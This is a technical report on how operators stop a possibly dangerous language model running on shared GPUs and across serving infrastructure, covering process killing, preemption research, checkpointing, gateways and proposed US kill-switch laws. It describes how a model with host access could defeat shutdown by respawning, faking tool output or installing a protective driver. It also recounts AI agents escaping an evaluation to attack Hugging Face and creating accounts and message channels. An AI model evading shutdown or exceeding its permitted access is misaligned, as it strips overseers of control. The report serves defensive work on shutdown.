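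Removing a MIG partition sometimes fails. In *Issue with Destroying Idle MIG Instance After Previous Use on A100*, a user ran a test program in two partitions, stopped one copy and tried to remove its partition while the other copy was still running. The driver destroyed the compute instance but not the GPU instance, which it reported as "in use by another client". Nobody answered the user's question. In *Unable to destroy compute instances after running collocated jobs with MIG*, another user could not remove two partitions on an H100 after training jobs had run in them side by side. The user could find no process holding the partitions and could not reset the GPU.

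Neither of these two isolated reports suggests that the neighbouring job was harmed. But they do mean that an operator should rely on ending the process to stop the model, and treat removing the partition as cleanup.

The nvidia-smi tool resets whole GPUs and cannot reset a single partition. Turning MIG off does not help either because, according to NVIDIA's instructions, the operator must first destroy every partition, including the one that contains the simulation.

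| Sharing mode | What the operator can stop | Risk to the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | The server process, with `kill` | Low; a device fault or a driver failure could still stop it |
| MPS, using a signal | The server process | Hangs, failures or corrupted data if the server had GPU work outstanding |
| MPS, using the termination command | The server's GPU work, and then its process | None from the command itself, according to NVIDIA; a fatal fault in the server before then would end the simulation |
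| MIG, separate GPU instances | The server process, and then its partition once idle | Low; a device fault or a reset of the whole GPU would still stop it |

### Draining and resetting the GPU

Sometimes ending the process is not enough, because the GPU is left in a bad state or the server might start again on it. An administrator can use NVIDIA's tools to drain the GPU, which closes it to new work. According to NVIDIA's *Drain states*, new processes cannot see a draining GPU, but those already using it continue.

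Draining alone therefore doesn't stop the model, but it is useful with `kill`. If an operator drains the GPU and then ends the server, no replacement can start there, and the simulation can run to its end. If the simulation crashes in the meantime, though, the engineering team can't restart it on that GPU until the drain is lifted. The operator also has to turn off persistence mode, a setting that keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU.

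Once the simulation has finished or saved a checkpoint, the operator can reset the GPU or detach it from the system. Neither works while a process is using the device. If the operator tries to detach the GPU while the simulation is running, the command fails and the GPU goes back to draining. This protects the simulation from a careless administrator, but it also lets one process that will not exit block a reset.

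Since the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, operators have been able to reset one GPU without resetting the others linked to it. On some Ampere machines, this requires NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software to be running. NVIDIA warns in its nvidia-smi manual that a reset may not work in all cases, and does not recommend it for production systems. A hung GPU is the kind most likely to need a reset, but it is also more likely to be unhealthy afterwards. If the GPU is still unhealthy after the reset, NVIDIA advises switching the whole machine off and on, which also stops the jobs on its other GPUs.

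The same tool can slow a GPU by lowering its power limit or clock speed, but these settings apply to the whole device, so they would slow the simulation too.

### When the job comes back

In many data centres, a cluster scheduler such as Kubernetes chooses a machine for each job and replaces jobs that fail. If an operator uses `kill` to end a server process, the scheduler may treat this as a failure and start another, possibly on a different machine.

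To stop the model for good, the operator has to change the state the scheduler maintains. In Kubernetes, this usually means setting the number of copies of the server to zero. Kubernetes then sends each copy a SIGTERM, waits 30 seconds by default, and sends a SIGKILL to any that remain. A server that ignored the SIGTERM could keep running for the full 30 seconds, long enough to generate 3,750 more tokens for each request at 8 milliseconds a token. The operator can shorten the wait, even to zero.

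Kubernetes also has a drain command, but it empties an entire machine instead of closing a single GPU. It would evict the simulation along with the model if Kubernetes managed both.

Evicting a server that uses MPS is risky because eviction ends the process with a signal, which is the case NVIDIA warns about. A well-behaved server would catch the SIGTERM, finish its GPU work and exit cleanly, but a hostile or frozen one would not. It is safer to run the MPS termination command first, and then immediately tell the scheduler not to replace the server. If a replacement has already connected to MPS, the operator has to end it the same way.

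The operator may have only a few seconds to end the process. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* reports that a 14-billion-parameter language model took 19.5 seconds to restart from scratch on an H100 and resume where it left off. About half of that time was spent loading the model's state into the GPU.

Some servers could return much faster. The same researchers built a recovery system in which a standby process waits beside the active one and shares its weights in GPU memory. When they crashed the active server on an older GPU, the standby was producing tokens again after 355 milliseconds. The standby detects a failure when a network-style connection to the active process closes, so it would presumably also take over after a deliberate `kill`. It runs outside MPS, so the list of MPS clients would not include it. An operator has to find and end the standby too, or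 the weights will stay in memory and the model will keep running.

### Models spread over several GPUs

An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, but the largest models do not. One common arrangement, tensor parallelism, splits each layer's calculations among several GPUs, which exchange partial results before moving on to the next layer. Suppose the operator's model runs this way on four GPUs, each of which also runs a simulation.

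If the operator ends the process on one GPU, the other three cannot finish their next exchange, and that copy of the model stops producing tokens. But the remaining processes may not exit. They can keep holding their share of the weights while they wait for the missing results, and their kernels may still occupy some cores. The three simulations beside them would then not get back all the memory and processing capacity that the model had been using.

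How long this lasts depends on the software that handles the exchange, which may end the job after a timeout. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot GPU VMs* suggests temporarily raising one such timeout to 3.6 million milliseconds (one hour) so that engineers can collect more information before a job aborts. The stranded processes could then wait that long. Ending all four parts is better, but the operator has to run the termination command for each part that uses MPS before killing it.

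MPS also makes accidental damage more likely here. A model that spans four GPUs connects them as client B does in NVIDIA's example, so a fatal fault on one GPU could end the MPS clients on all four. The researchers' modified driver prevented this in a small test. They ran a language model across two GPUs and caused a fault in a client that shared one of them. Only that client ended, and the model answered all 471 requests correctly.

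Even when the operator has ended every part, the model's copies on other machines keep running. A scheduler can stop all the copies it manages with one change, so for a large model, using the scheduler is better than acting on any single GPU. The scheduler cannot control copies in another company's data centre or copies that someone started without it.

### What the operator has to trust

Every method in this section relies on the host's software. Linux has to deliver the signal, the driver has to dismantle the context, and the MPS control program has to pass on the request. A model with administrator access to the host can interfere with any of these steps. It could start new copies of itself as fast as the operator ended them, or alter the tools to report success when nothing had stopped. The researchers' changes to NVIDIA's driver show how much a modified driver can control. An attacker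 with administrator access could install one that protected the model, unless the machine accepted only drivers with an approved signature.

These tools can fail without any attacker. A process that is running driver code when a SIGKILL arrives cannot exit until that code returns, and a bug can prevent it from ever returning. In *Unkillable PyTorch CUDA 12.9 NVIDIA Driver 580 Process on Ubuntu 24.04*, a user sent `kill -9` to a Python program, but it kept using processor time. The user then tried to reset the GPU, but nvidia-smi reported that the device did not support resets. In *Kernel OOPS*, users of the Go-playing program KataGo described a driver fault that sometimes occurred when they pressed Ctrl+C. KataGo hung, `kill -9` had no effect, and every other program that tried to use the GPU also hung. An operator in that position would probably have to restart the machine, which would also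 stop the simulation.

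## Interrupting work that is already running

An operator who only suspects the language model may prefer to take it off the GPU first and decide later whether to end it. This requires preemption, interrupting running work so that other work can use the processor. Several research systems can preempt a GPU job in well under a millisecond. Their designers wanted urgent jobs, such as chatbots, to respond quickly on GPUs shared with less urgent work. In a shutdown, the operator would treat the language model as the less urgent job.

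### Why a GPU is slow to interrupt

An operating system can take a CPU away from one process and give it to another within a few microseconds, according to Pavlidakis, Mavridis and colleagues, in *TReM*. A CPU core's registers hold a few kilobytes at most, so there is little to save. A typical GPU kernel, by contrast, launches thousands of blocks with hundreds of threads each, and the running threads keep their working values in the registers and shared memory of every core. Liu and colleagues calculate how much an A100 may have to save:

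108 cores × (256 KB of registers + 164 KB of shared memory) ≈ 44 MB

Their A100 moves 1.5 trillion bytes a second, so saving one job's 44 MB and loading another's takes about 59 microseconds.

*Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) describes how a GPU interrupts a running kernel to switch to another job. The GPU's command processor interrupts the cores, which halt the kernel and jump to a handler routine. The handler copies the kernel's state to the GPU's own DRAM and ends the kernel. The GPU then starts the next job's kernel and restores its state, so that job continues from where it stopped.

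The hardware already interrupts running work whenever a process's turn runs out. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) gives an example in which each time-slice group gets 2 milliseconds. The scheduler then interrupts any unfinished work and moves to the next group on its list, called the runlist.

Interrupting a running kernel on demand is difficult. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Hummingbird* that NVIDIA GPUs do not let users preempt a kernel after submitting it. A program can give some of its streams a higher priority, and Pavlidakis and colleagues tested this on a small Quadro P1000. The delay to the high-priority kernel grew in proportion to the running time of the low-priority one, so stream priorities did not provide a fast interruption, at least on that card.

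### Waiting and resetting

*GPREEMPT* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) divides earlier preemption systems into wait-based and reset-based ones. A wait-based system lets the running work reach a stopping point, such as the end of a kernel, before starting the urgent job. This works for almost any program, but the delay depends on what the program is doing. Hu and colleagues found that the kernels of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took from 5 microseconds to 7.49 milliseconds on an A100.

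A reset-based system kills the running kernel and later restarts it from the beginning. *Microsecond-scale Preemption for Concurrent GPU-accelerated DNN Inferences* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes REEF, a system that works this way. Resetting is fast because the GPU saves nothing, but it is safe only if the kernel is idempotent, meaning that running it again gives the same result. A kernel that adds two arrays and writes the sums to a third can be rerun safely, but rerunning one that adds 1 to every number in an array would increase some numbers twice. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2023) therefore rule out resetting for software that controls physical machinery.

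It is also hard to know in advance which kernels are safe to reset. In *Accurate and Ultra-Fast Launch-Time Validation of Idempotency for GPU Kernels*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) examined 547 kernels from six popular applications and found that 490 were idempotent, and so safe to reset, with some inputs but not others.

This matters if the operator resumes the model after a false alarm, because a server that continued from half-changed data could give wrong answers. If the operator never intends to resume the model, the problem doesn't arise, because nobody will rerun the kernel.

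### GPreempt

Fan and colleagues' system, GPreempt, avoids both drawbacks by using the hardware's own context switch, which it controls through time slices. When the low-priority job's slice expires, the hardware saves the job's state and the urgent job takes over the cores. The low-priority job can later continue from the same point, so its kernels do not have to be idempotent.

The switch still takes time, but GPreempt does much of it before the urgent request needs the GPU. Such a request normally begins with the host preparing data for the GPU. GPreempt uses a hint that the request is coming to start the switch during this preparation, so the cores are free when the data is ready. Fan and colleagues report a preemption latency within 40 microseconds, comparable to running the urgent tasks alone.

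A shutdown order has no data to prepare, so an operator would have to wait for the whole switch. Based on Liu and colleagues' figures, saving the model's state on an A100 would take about 30 microseconds. The operator would also have to wait for the order to reach the GPU and for the current slice to end.

GPreempt did less well when Liu and colleagues compared it with their own system on an A100. It kept total throughput high but did not protect the response times of a language model that shared the GPU with an image generator. This would matter less in a shutdown, because a model that gets no more turns cannot slow the simulation. But GPreempt is designed to let the low-priority job continue once the urgent one has finished, so an operator would need another control to keep the model off the GPU.

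### Aborting kernels and splitting them

TReM, an earlier system, aborts a task without saving anything. It launches each of the job's kernels from a small single-threaded wrapper kernel, which repeatedly checks a flag in memory the host can also write to. When the scheduler sets the flag, the wrapper executes a trap instruction that aborts the job's kernel. This takes about 5 milliseconds, however many threads the kernel has. The trap leaves the old process unable to use the GPU, so TReM keeps spare processes ready, and the next task starts 17 milliseconds later. When Pavlidakis and colleagues killed the host process instead, the next kernel waited about 3 seconds.

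TReM runs the aborted task again later. In tests on workloads based on real traces, it reduced missed service targets by up to 10% and wasted 3% of the computation on repeated work. The waste stayed low partly because TReM aborts the tasks that started most recently. A simulation that has run for two days would lose much more, and Pavlidakis and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints for jobs that run for days. If the operator aborts only the language model, only its unfinished replies are lost. Under MPS, however, the trap might end the simulation too, as most fatal faults do.

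Hummingbird also waits for running work to finish, but it makes the wait very short by splitting each low-priority kernel into smaller kernels that contain only some of its thread blocks. This helps because a kernel may run for milliseconds, but its individual blocks rarely do. Hu and colleagues found that 99.999% of blocks finished within 400 microseconds across a range of AI workloads on an A100.

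Hummingbird first profiles the kernel to choose the size of the pieces. Each piece should have just enough blocks to occupy all the cores or use all the memory bandwidth, because a smaller piece would leave hardware idle without finishing any sooner. The pieces took 77 microseconds on average. Hummingbird also keeps the queue of submitted work short, so an urgent job waits for at most one piece.

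In tests on L40S, A100 and H100 GPUs, urgent jobs met their response-time targets almost as often as when they ran alone, with a drop of less than 1%. Low-priority jobs completed 2.4 times as much work as they did under REEF.

### Preemption latency and token time

Suppose the operator's model runs on an A100 and takes 8 milliseconds per token, the earlier estimate for 8 billion parameters. The number of tokens it can add to each reply before it stops is:

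tokens added = time to stop ÷ time per token

| What the operator waits for | Time to stop | Tokens added to each reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPreempt's preemption | 40 microseconds | 0.005 |
| A 400-microsecond block under Hummingbird | 400 microseconds | 0.05 |
| A full time slice in Bakita and Anderson's example | 2 milliseconds | 0.25 |
| TReM's abort | 5 milliseconds | 0.6 |
| The longest Llama kernel Hu and colleagues report | 7.49 milliseconds | 0.9 |

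The figures come from different hardware, but all are shorter than the time the model needs to generate one token. Even waiting for the longest kernel to finish would be fast enough if the driver discards the kernels queued behind it. Replacing TReM with GPreempt would save about 0.6 of a token. Faster detection would help far more than faster preemption, because each reply can grow by 1,250 tokens if the operator takes ten seconds to read an alert and respond.

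Stopping the GPU also cannot recall tokens the server has already sent. If another program is carrying out a command the model just wrote, the operator has to stop that program separately.

### Keeping the model off the GPU

A preempted job returns at its next turn unless something removes it from the runlist. Liu and colleagues built Ghost, a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver that can remove it. They found that NVIDIA's closed firmware lets the driver control preemption only through time-slice groups and the lengths of their turns. Ghost provides these controls as settings for each process. An operator could shorten the model's turns to throttle it, or freeze the model and unfreeze it after a false alarm. Ghost can also detach a process's groups from the runlist, so the hardware scheduler no longer considers them.

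Ghost can also limit each process's memory and move anything above the limit to the host, which would free space occupied by a frozen model. The standard driver has no such limits. When memory runs short, it chooses pages to move largely by how recently the GPU used them, so one job can push out another's data. To keep track of which process owns each page, Ghost redirects memory allocations through NVIDIA's Unified Virtual Memory (UVM), which lets the driver move pages between the GPU and the host. This reduces performance by about 1%.

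Liu and colleagues found that the GPU cannot switch promptly between processes while it is waiting for missing memory pages. A job that constantly moves data in and out of GPU memory can therefore delay other jobs on the same GPU. The estimate of tens of microseconds for a switch does not include this delay.

Ghost cannot isolate processes completely. Current GPUs cannot fully clear or divide the L2 cache between processes that take turns, so one process may be able to learn something about another from timing.

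Ghost controls whole processes and does not track their streams separately, so it could freeze the model server but not a single customer's request. If the model and the simulation were MPS clients in the same time-slice group, freezing by group could not freeze the model alone.

### Saving a suspended model

An operator can free the GPU completely and still keep the model's state by copying that state elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing CUDA Applications with CRIU* describes cuda-checkpoint, a tool that suspends the GPU side of one process. The tool blocks any new driver call that would launch work or change the GPU's state, and waits for the process's submitted work to finish. It then copies the process's GPU memory to the host and releases the GPU. The simulation can use the freed memory, and the model can continue once the tool has copied everything back.

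The server's CPU threads keep running throughout, and some servers, such as Ollama, detect a GPU task that has stopped responding and restart it (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, *CRIUgpu*, 2025). Their system combines cuda-checkpoint with CRIU, an open-source tool that saves running Linux processes. It suspends the CPU and GPU sides together and writes both to disk as one snapshot.

Stoyanov and colleagues timed this for models in training:

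| Model | GPU | GPU memory used | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | H100 | 54 GB | 77 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | A100 | 54 GB | 146 seconds | 99 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | H100 | 58 GB | 89 seconds | 43 seconds |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | A100 | 58 GB | 131 seconds | 145 seconds |

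Memory use predicts saving time better than model size does. On the H100, GPT-2 XL took longer to save than Llama, although it has less than a fifth as many parameters, and it was using slightly more memory. Storage also affects saving time. The test machines had hard disks, and writing to disk took 47 of the 77 seconds for Llama on the H100.

The model stops well before the save is complete. For GPT-2 XL, blocking new work and waiting for existing work to finish took about half a second, and copying the GPU's memory to the host took another 28 seconds. An inference server that took half a second to stop could produce about 60 more tokens per reply, at 8 milliseconds per token. Half a second is much slower than GPreempt but faster than most human decisions.

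The copying could be faster. Moving 58 GB in 28 seconds is about 2 GB a second, while a full-width PCIe 5.0 link can carry roughly 60 GB a second. Finn, in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, also found that the tool's transfers fall far short of the link's capacity. The operator could also save time by copying only what has changed since the last snapshot, provided there is one. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight*, report that this reduced checkpoint size by 86.6% and the delay by 43.8%.

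The software also limits which jobs an operator can save. As of driver version 550, cuda-checkpoint could not handle UVM memory, which Ghost gives every process, so the two methods might not work together. In 2025, cuda-checkpoint did not support NCCL, the NVIDIA library that many large models depend on to exchange data between GPUs. CRIUgpu can restore a snapshot only on the same number and type of GPUs.

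Companies have begun using this technology to start model servers faster. According to Photoroom's *How we cut GPU cold starts from minutes to seconds*, NVIDIA released a stable version for its Dynamo serving software in June 2026. This version can save a loaded server and restore it later, potentially on another machine.

If the only safe response is to cut the GPU's power, the operator could suspend the model, save only the simulation to disk and then switch off the chip. The engineering team would lose minutes instead of two days, provided that the tools support its solver. *PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can save a GPU process while it keeps running, so the simulation might not even have to pause.

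### Why investigators may want the model's state

A snapshot of the server would include the requests it was handling, its partly written replies, the KV cache, and any plans or tool results still in the program's memory. Investigators could use these to work out what the model was doing and whether a particular customer had prompted it. They could also restore the snapshot on an isolated machine and see how the model continues. Some operators may have a legal duty to preserve such evidence.

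GPU memory made up over 80% of every snapshot that Stoyanov and colleagues measured, so saving only the CPU side would miss most of the data. But a snapshot covers only one moment, so it would not include conversations that the server had already deleted. Investigators would need separate logs for those.

Keeping the state also creates a risk, because the snapshot contains a working copy of a possibly dangerous model. Anyone who obtains the file and a suitable GPU may be able to restart it, so the operator has to protect the snapshot at least as carefully as the weights. Killing the process avoids creating this extra copy and may be the better choice when the operator already knows what went wrong.

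### When the job is hostile

Researchers built these systems to improve performance, and some of their assumptions fail if a job is designed to avoid being stopped. TReM works only if the job's kernels start inside its wrapper. Hummingbird works only if the kernels pass through its splitter and consist of short blocks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that block lengths "depend on the programmer". Their measurements come from ordinary AI workloads, whose developers had no reason to make preemption difficult.

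Bakita and Anderson describe the same weakness in software that divides a GPU's cores between jobs by relying on each job to give up cores it should not use. One misbehaving block can break this partitioning, but not partitioning enforced by hardware. Time-slice preemption has a similar advantage, because the hardware interrupts a job without its cooperation. GPreempt and Ghost are therefore better starting points for a shutdown mechanism than TReM or Hummingbird.

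NVIDIA's checkpoint tool relies on the job because it waits for submitted work to finish. CRIUgpu limits this wait to 10 seconds by default. If the time runs out, it tries to return the job to its original state so the job can carry on. This is sensible for a cloud customer whose training run should survive a failed save, but it is wrong for a dangerous model, where an operator would want the process ended immediately if suspension fails. CRIUgpu's version for AMD hardware is better suited to stopping a dangerous model because it removes the job's queues from the GPU and saves the state of the interrupted work instead of waiting for it to finish.

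Ghost's design accounts for hostile programs, within limits. It can ask a program to give up memory, but it moves the pages anyway if the program doesn't comply. Its security model assumes that jobs have no kernel privileges (the operating system's highest level of access) and that the operating system, driver and GPU firmware are trustworthy. Like the tools for ending a process, it offers no protection once a model controls the host.

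## Stopping a model where it is served

If the operator ends or preempts the model server on one H100, the model's other copies keep running. A company that serves a model to customers can act on all the copies at once, because every customer request passes through software it controls. That software also records who sent each request, so the company can stop one customer's work without stopping anyone else's.

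### From the gateway to the GPU

A customer's request first reaches a gateway, a program that checks the customer's key, limits how many requests each account may send, and logs the request. The gateway then picks a replica to send the request to. Each replica is a complete copy of the model, running on one GPU or on several that split the work. The operator in the example might have ten replicas of the 8-billion-parameter model, one of which shares its H100 with the fluid simulation.

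Inside each replica, a scheduler separate from the cluster scheduler decides which requests the GPU works on. Early servers ran each batch of requests until the longest reply was complete, so short replies had to wait for long ones. Modern servers generally use continuous batching. Each decode step produces one token for every request in the batch, and after each step the scheduler removes finished replies and admits waiting requests if the KV cache has room for them.

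### Cancelling one reply

Continuous batching makes it easy to cancel a single request. The gateway sends the replica a cancel signal for that request, and the scheduler leaves it out of the next step and frees its part of the KV cache. The other requests have their own entries in the cache, so their replies continue. Many servers already do this when a user closes the connection before a reply is finished.

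The GPU cannot drop a request in the middle of a step, so the delay depends on how long a step takes. When memory limits decode, this is roughly:

time per step = (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Llama 3.1 8B stores 131,072 bytes per token in the cache. A batch of 32 requests with 2,000 tokens each adds 8.4 GB to the 16 GB of weights, and an A100 needs about 12 milliseconds to read it all. A reply cancelled during that step would gain at most one more token. Cancelling during prefill can take longer, because an 8,000-token prompt requires at least 1.3 × 10^14 operations, or 0.4 seconds at the A100's peak speed. Many servers split long prompts into chunks so that the scheduler can intervene between them.

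Cancelling requests does little to help the simulation, however. By the same formula, removing one of the 32 requests shortens each step by about 1%. Removing 31 of them shortens it by only a third, because the GPU must still read all the weights to produce one token for the last request. As long as any request remains, the server keeps running steps and competing with the simulation for the GPU. Once the last request is gone, the simulation has the processor to itself, but the server still holds the weights in memory, and usually the space it reserved for the cache, until someone ends its process.

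### From refusing requests to withdrawing the model

If the provider refuses new requests but lets the running ones finish, a 1,000-token reply could continue for another 12 seconds. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Each tool's result normally goes back to the model as a new request, so refusing new requests stops an agent at its next step, even if its task would have taken hours.

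To suspend an account, the provider rejects the customer's key at the gateway and cancels any requests already running under it. If only one person uses the account, the suspension affects nobody else. But if the customer is a business that has built a product on the model, the suspension cuts off all of that product's users. An offender who has a second account or somebody else's key can still use the model.

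Disabling a tool removes one way for the model to act but leaves it able to write. The provider can do this reliably only for tools it runs itself. If a customer's own program reads the model's replies and executes any commands in them, the provider can't switch that program off and would have to stop the replies instead.

The provider can also cut capacity by closing some of the replicas. This is less selective than limiting one account's requests, because everybody waits longer, and the queue keeps growing if requests arrive faster than the remaining replicas can answer them. The model does less work in total, but a reply that has already started slows down only slightly. Closing replicas could even hurt the simulation, because the gateway would send more traffic to the replica beside it.

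Finally, the provider can withdraw the model altogether. The gateway rejects all requests for it or redirects them to an earlier version, and the cluster scheduler shuts down the model's replicas.

| Action | Loss to other users | Effect on a simulation sharing the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | Nobody can start a new request | It gets the processor back when the running replies end |
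| Cancel one reply | None | Almost none |
| Suspend an account | Everyone behind that account loses access | Little, unless no other account was using that replica |
| Disable a tool | Everyone who relies on the tool loses it | Little, because the server keeps producing text |
| Cut capacity | Longer waits | It gains if its neighbour closes, but may slow down if other replicas close |
| Withdraw the model | All its users lose it | It gets the processor back, and the memory once the server's process ends |

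None of these actions requires the GPU to identify what it is running. The operator has to trust the gateway and the replica's scheduler instead. A gateway on a separate machine can still cut off customers after a model has taken over the host of one replica. But the gateway can't stop that model from sending requests to itself, so somebody has to act on the host or the chip.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

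American legislators have proposed making some of these controls compulsory. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, to write rules within 90 days of enactment. In the text that Lieu's office published, a covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

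- stop inference of its AI system
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the terms of service
- shut the system down.

Each of these has a counterpart at the gateway or the replica. The bill does not specify the method, so a company could comply by rejecting requests or by cutting the power to a whole cluster. The two methods would affect any simulation sharing the GPUs very differently.

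The bill also describes a graduated response to a credible risk. The measures include throttling the system's inference rate, user access or computing power. They also include disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency writes in an explainer on the bill that companies would have to maintain the ability to throttle systems and disable individual capabilities, but the bill only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring this. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

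After a covered incident, the Secretary could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then check compliance, for example through an audit or inspection. The duty to preserve does not explicitly cover the KV cache or a server's other working state. A company that killed its servers without first taking a snapshot of the running process might therefore satisfy the law but lose evidence.

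A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for an order.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company could avoid a penalty for a trivial violation or a technical defect by correcting it within 30 days of discovering it.

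### Which systems and incidents it covers

A system falls under the bill if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it offers such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and if the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The Secretary would update both definitions every year.

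The model in the example would be far too small for the Act to cover. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23 operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second and cost $3 an hour, training would cost about $1.5 million. The Act is aimed at models that fill many GPUs and rarely share them with a simulation.

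Four kinds of event count as a covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by altering its safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without authorisation.

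All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The exclusion matters because the incident that prompted the bill began in a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act would cover such a case. The text can be argued either way. The agents were taking part in a structured test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were plainly not part of one.

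### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on the same day. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

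Section 8, which sets out these orders, differs from the Kill Switch Act mainly in timing and scope. The Secretary of Commerce could act before any harm had occurred, but only if a single incident threatened to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which is a much higher threshold than the Kill Switch Act's. An order could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from serving it to customers, while the Kill Switch Act gives no explicit power over training.

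Orders under section 8 would also expire, provisional ones after at most 45 days and final ones after at most 90. The Secretary could renew them only by again finding an imminent risk. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison. But section 8 does not require companies to build in advance the means of stopping a model, so an order might reach a company that had never practised carrying one out.

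Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, just elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

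### The dispute over a legal kill switch

The sponsors argue in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening. They say the government needs clear authority to order a shutdown, with responses that match the severity of the incident. Moran presents this as a way to keep humans in control while AI continues to advance.

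Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, disputes this in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as their target and stop competing on safety. American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the burden could put American developers at a disadvantage. He considers a government-mandated switch over any communications technology extremely dangerous if abused. The article compares it to the "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010, which failed partly because of worries about free speech and a single point of failure.

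The Hugging Face attack supports Thierer's argument about speed. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July, so no official could have ordered OpenAI to stop them in time. The bill's duty to maintain a shutdown capability is easier to defend than its emergency order, because the company can use the capability itself without waiting for the government.

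Stopping a model where it is served is less like a single point of failure than building switches into chips, because there would be no central key for an attacker to steal. Anadolu Agency points out that each company would carry out its own shutdown, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers.

Thierer's concern about abuse has more support in the text. After a covered incident, an order could suspend any pattern of use that the Secretary considered likely to breach a company's terms of service, and those terms can forbid lawful speech. The order would have to be proportionate, but it would have no expiry date, so a company that thought it excessive would have to rely on the Secretary or the courts to lift it.

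### OpenAI's containment in July

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident shows how much a company may have to stop when it finds a dangerous model inside its own systems. The agents in the incident ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI used only for internal research. They worked in a research environment, so suspending a customer's account would not have stopped them.

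OpenAI had an early chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal software service and caused it to fail, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed cyber evaluations two days later, and on 8 July agents began reaching the internet.

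After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July it blocked the evaluation from running at all. It also cut outbound network access for every workload in that part of its research environment, including those unrelated to the attack. This disabled tools for all of them, in that their programs could still run but could not reach outside systems.

Stopping the evaluation did not undo what the agents had set up. Responders also had to end six groups of containers the agents had created, remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 software repositories the agents had used to pass messages. A provider that only cancelled the model's requests would have left all of these in place.

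Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the internal model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. Finding this version took nine days from the first containment measures, even though these were OpenAI's own research workloads.

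According to the report, the agents' activity did not affect the functioning or availability of OpenAI's products. The containment measures applied to the company's research systems, where they also interrupted other work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused inference on its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload individually before letting it resume.

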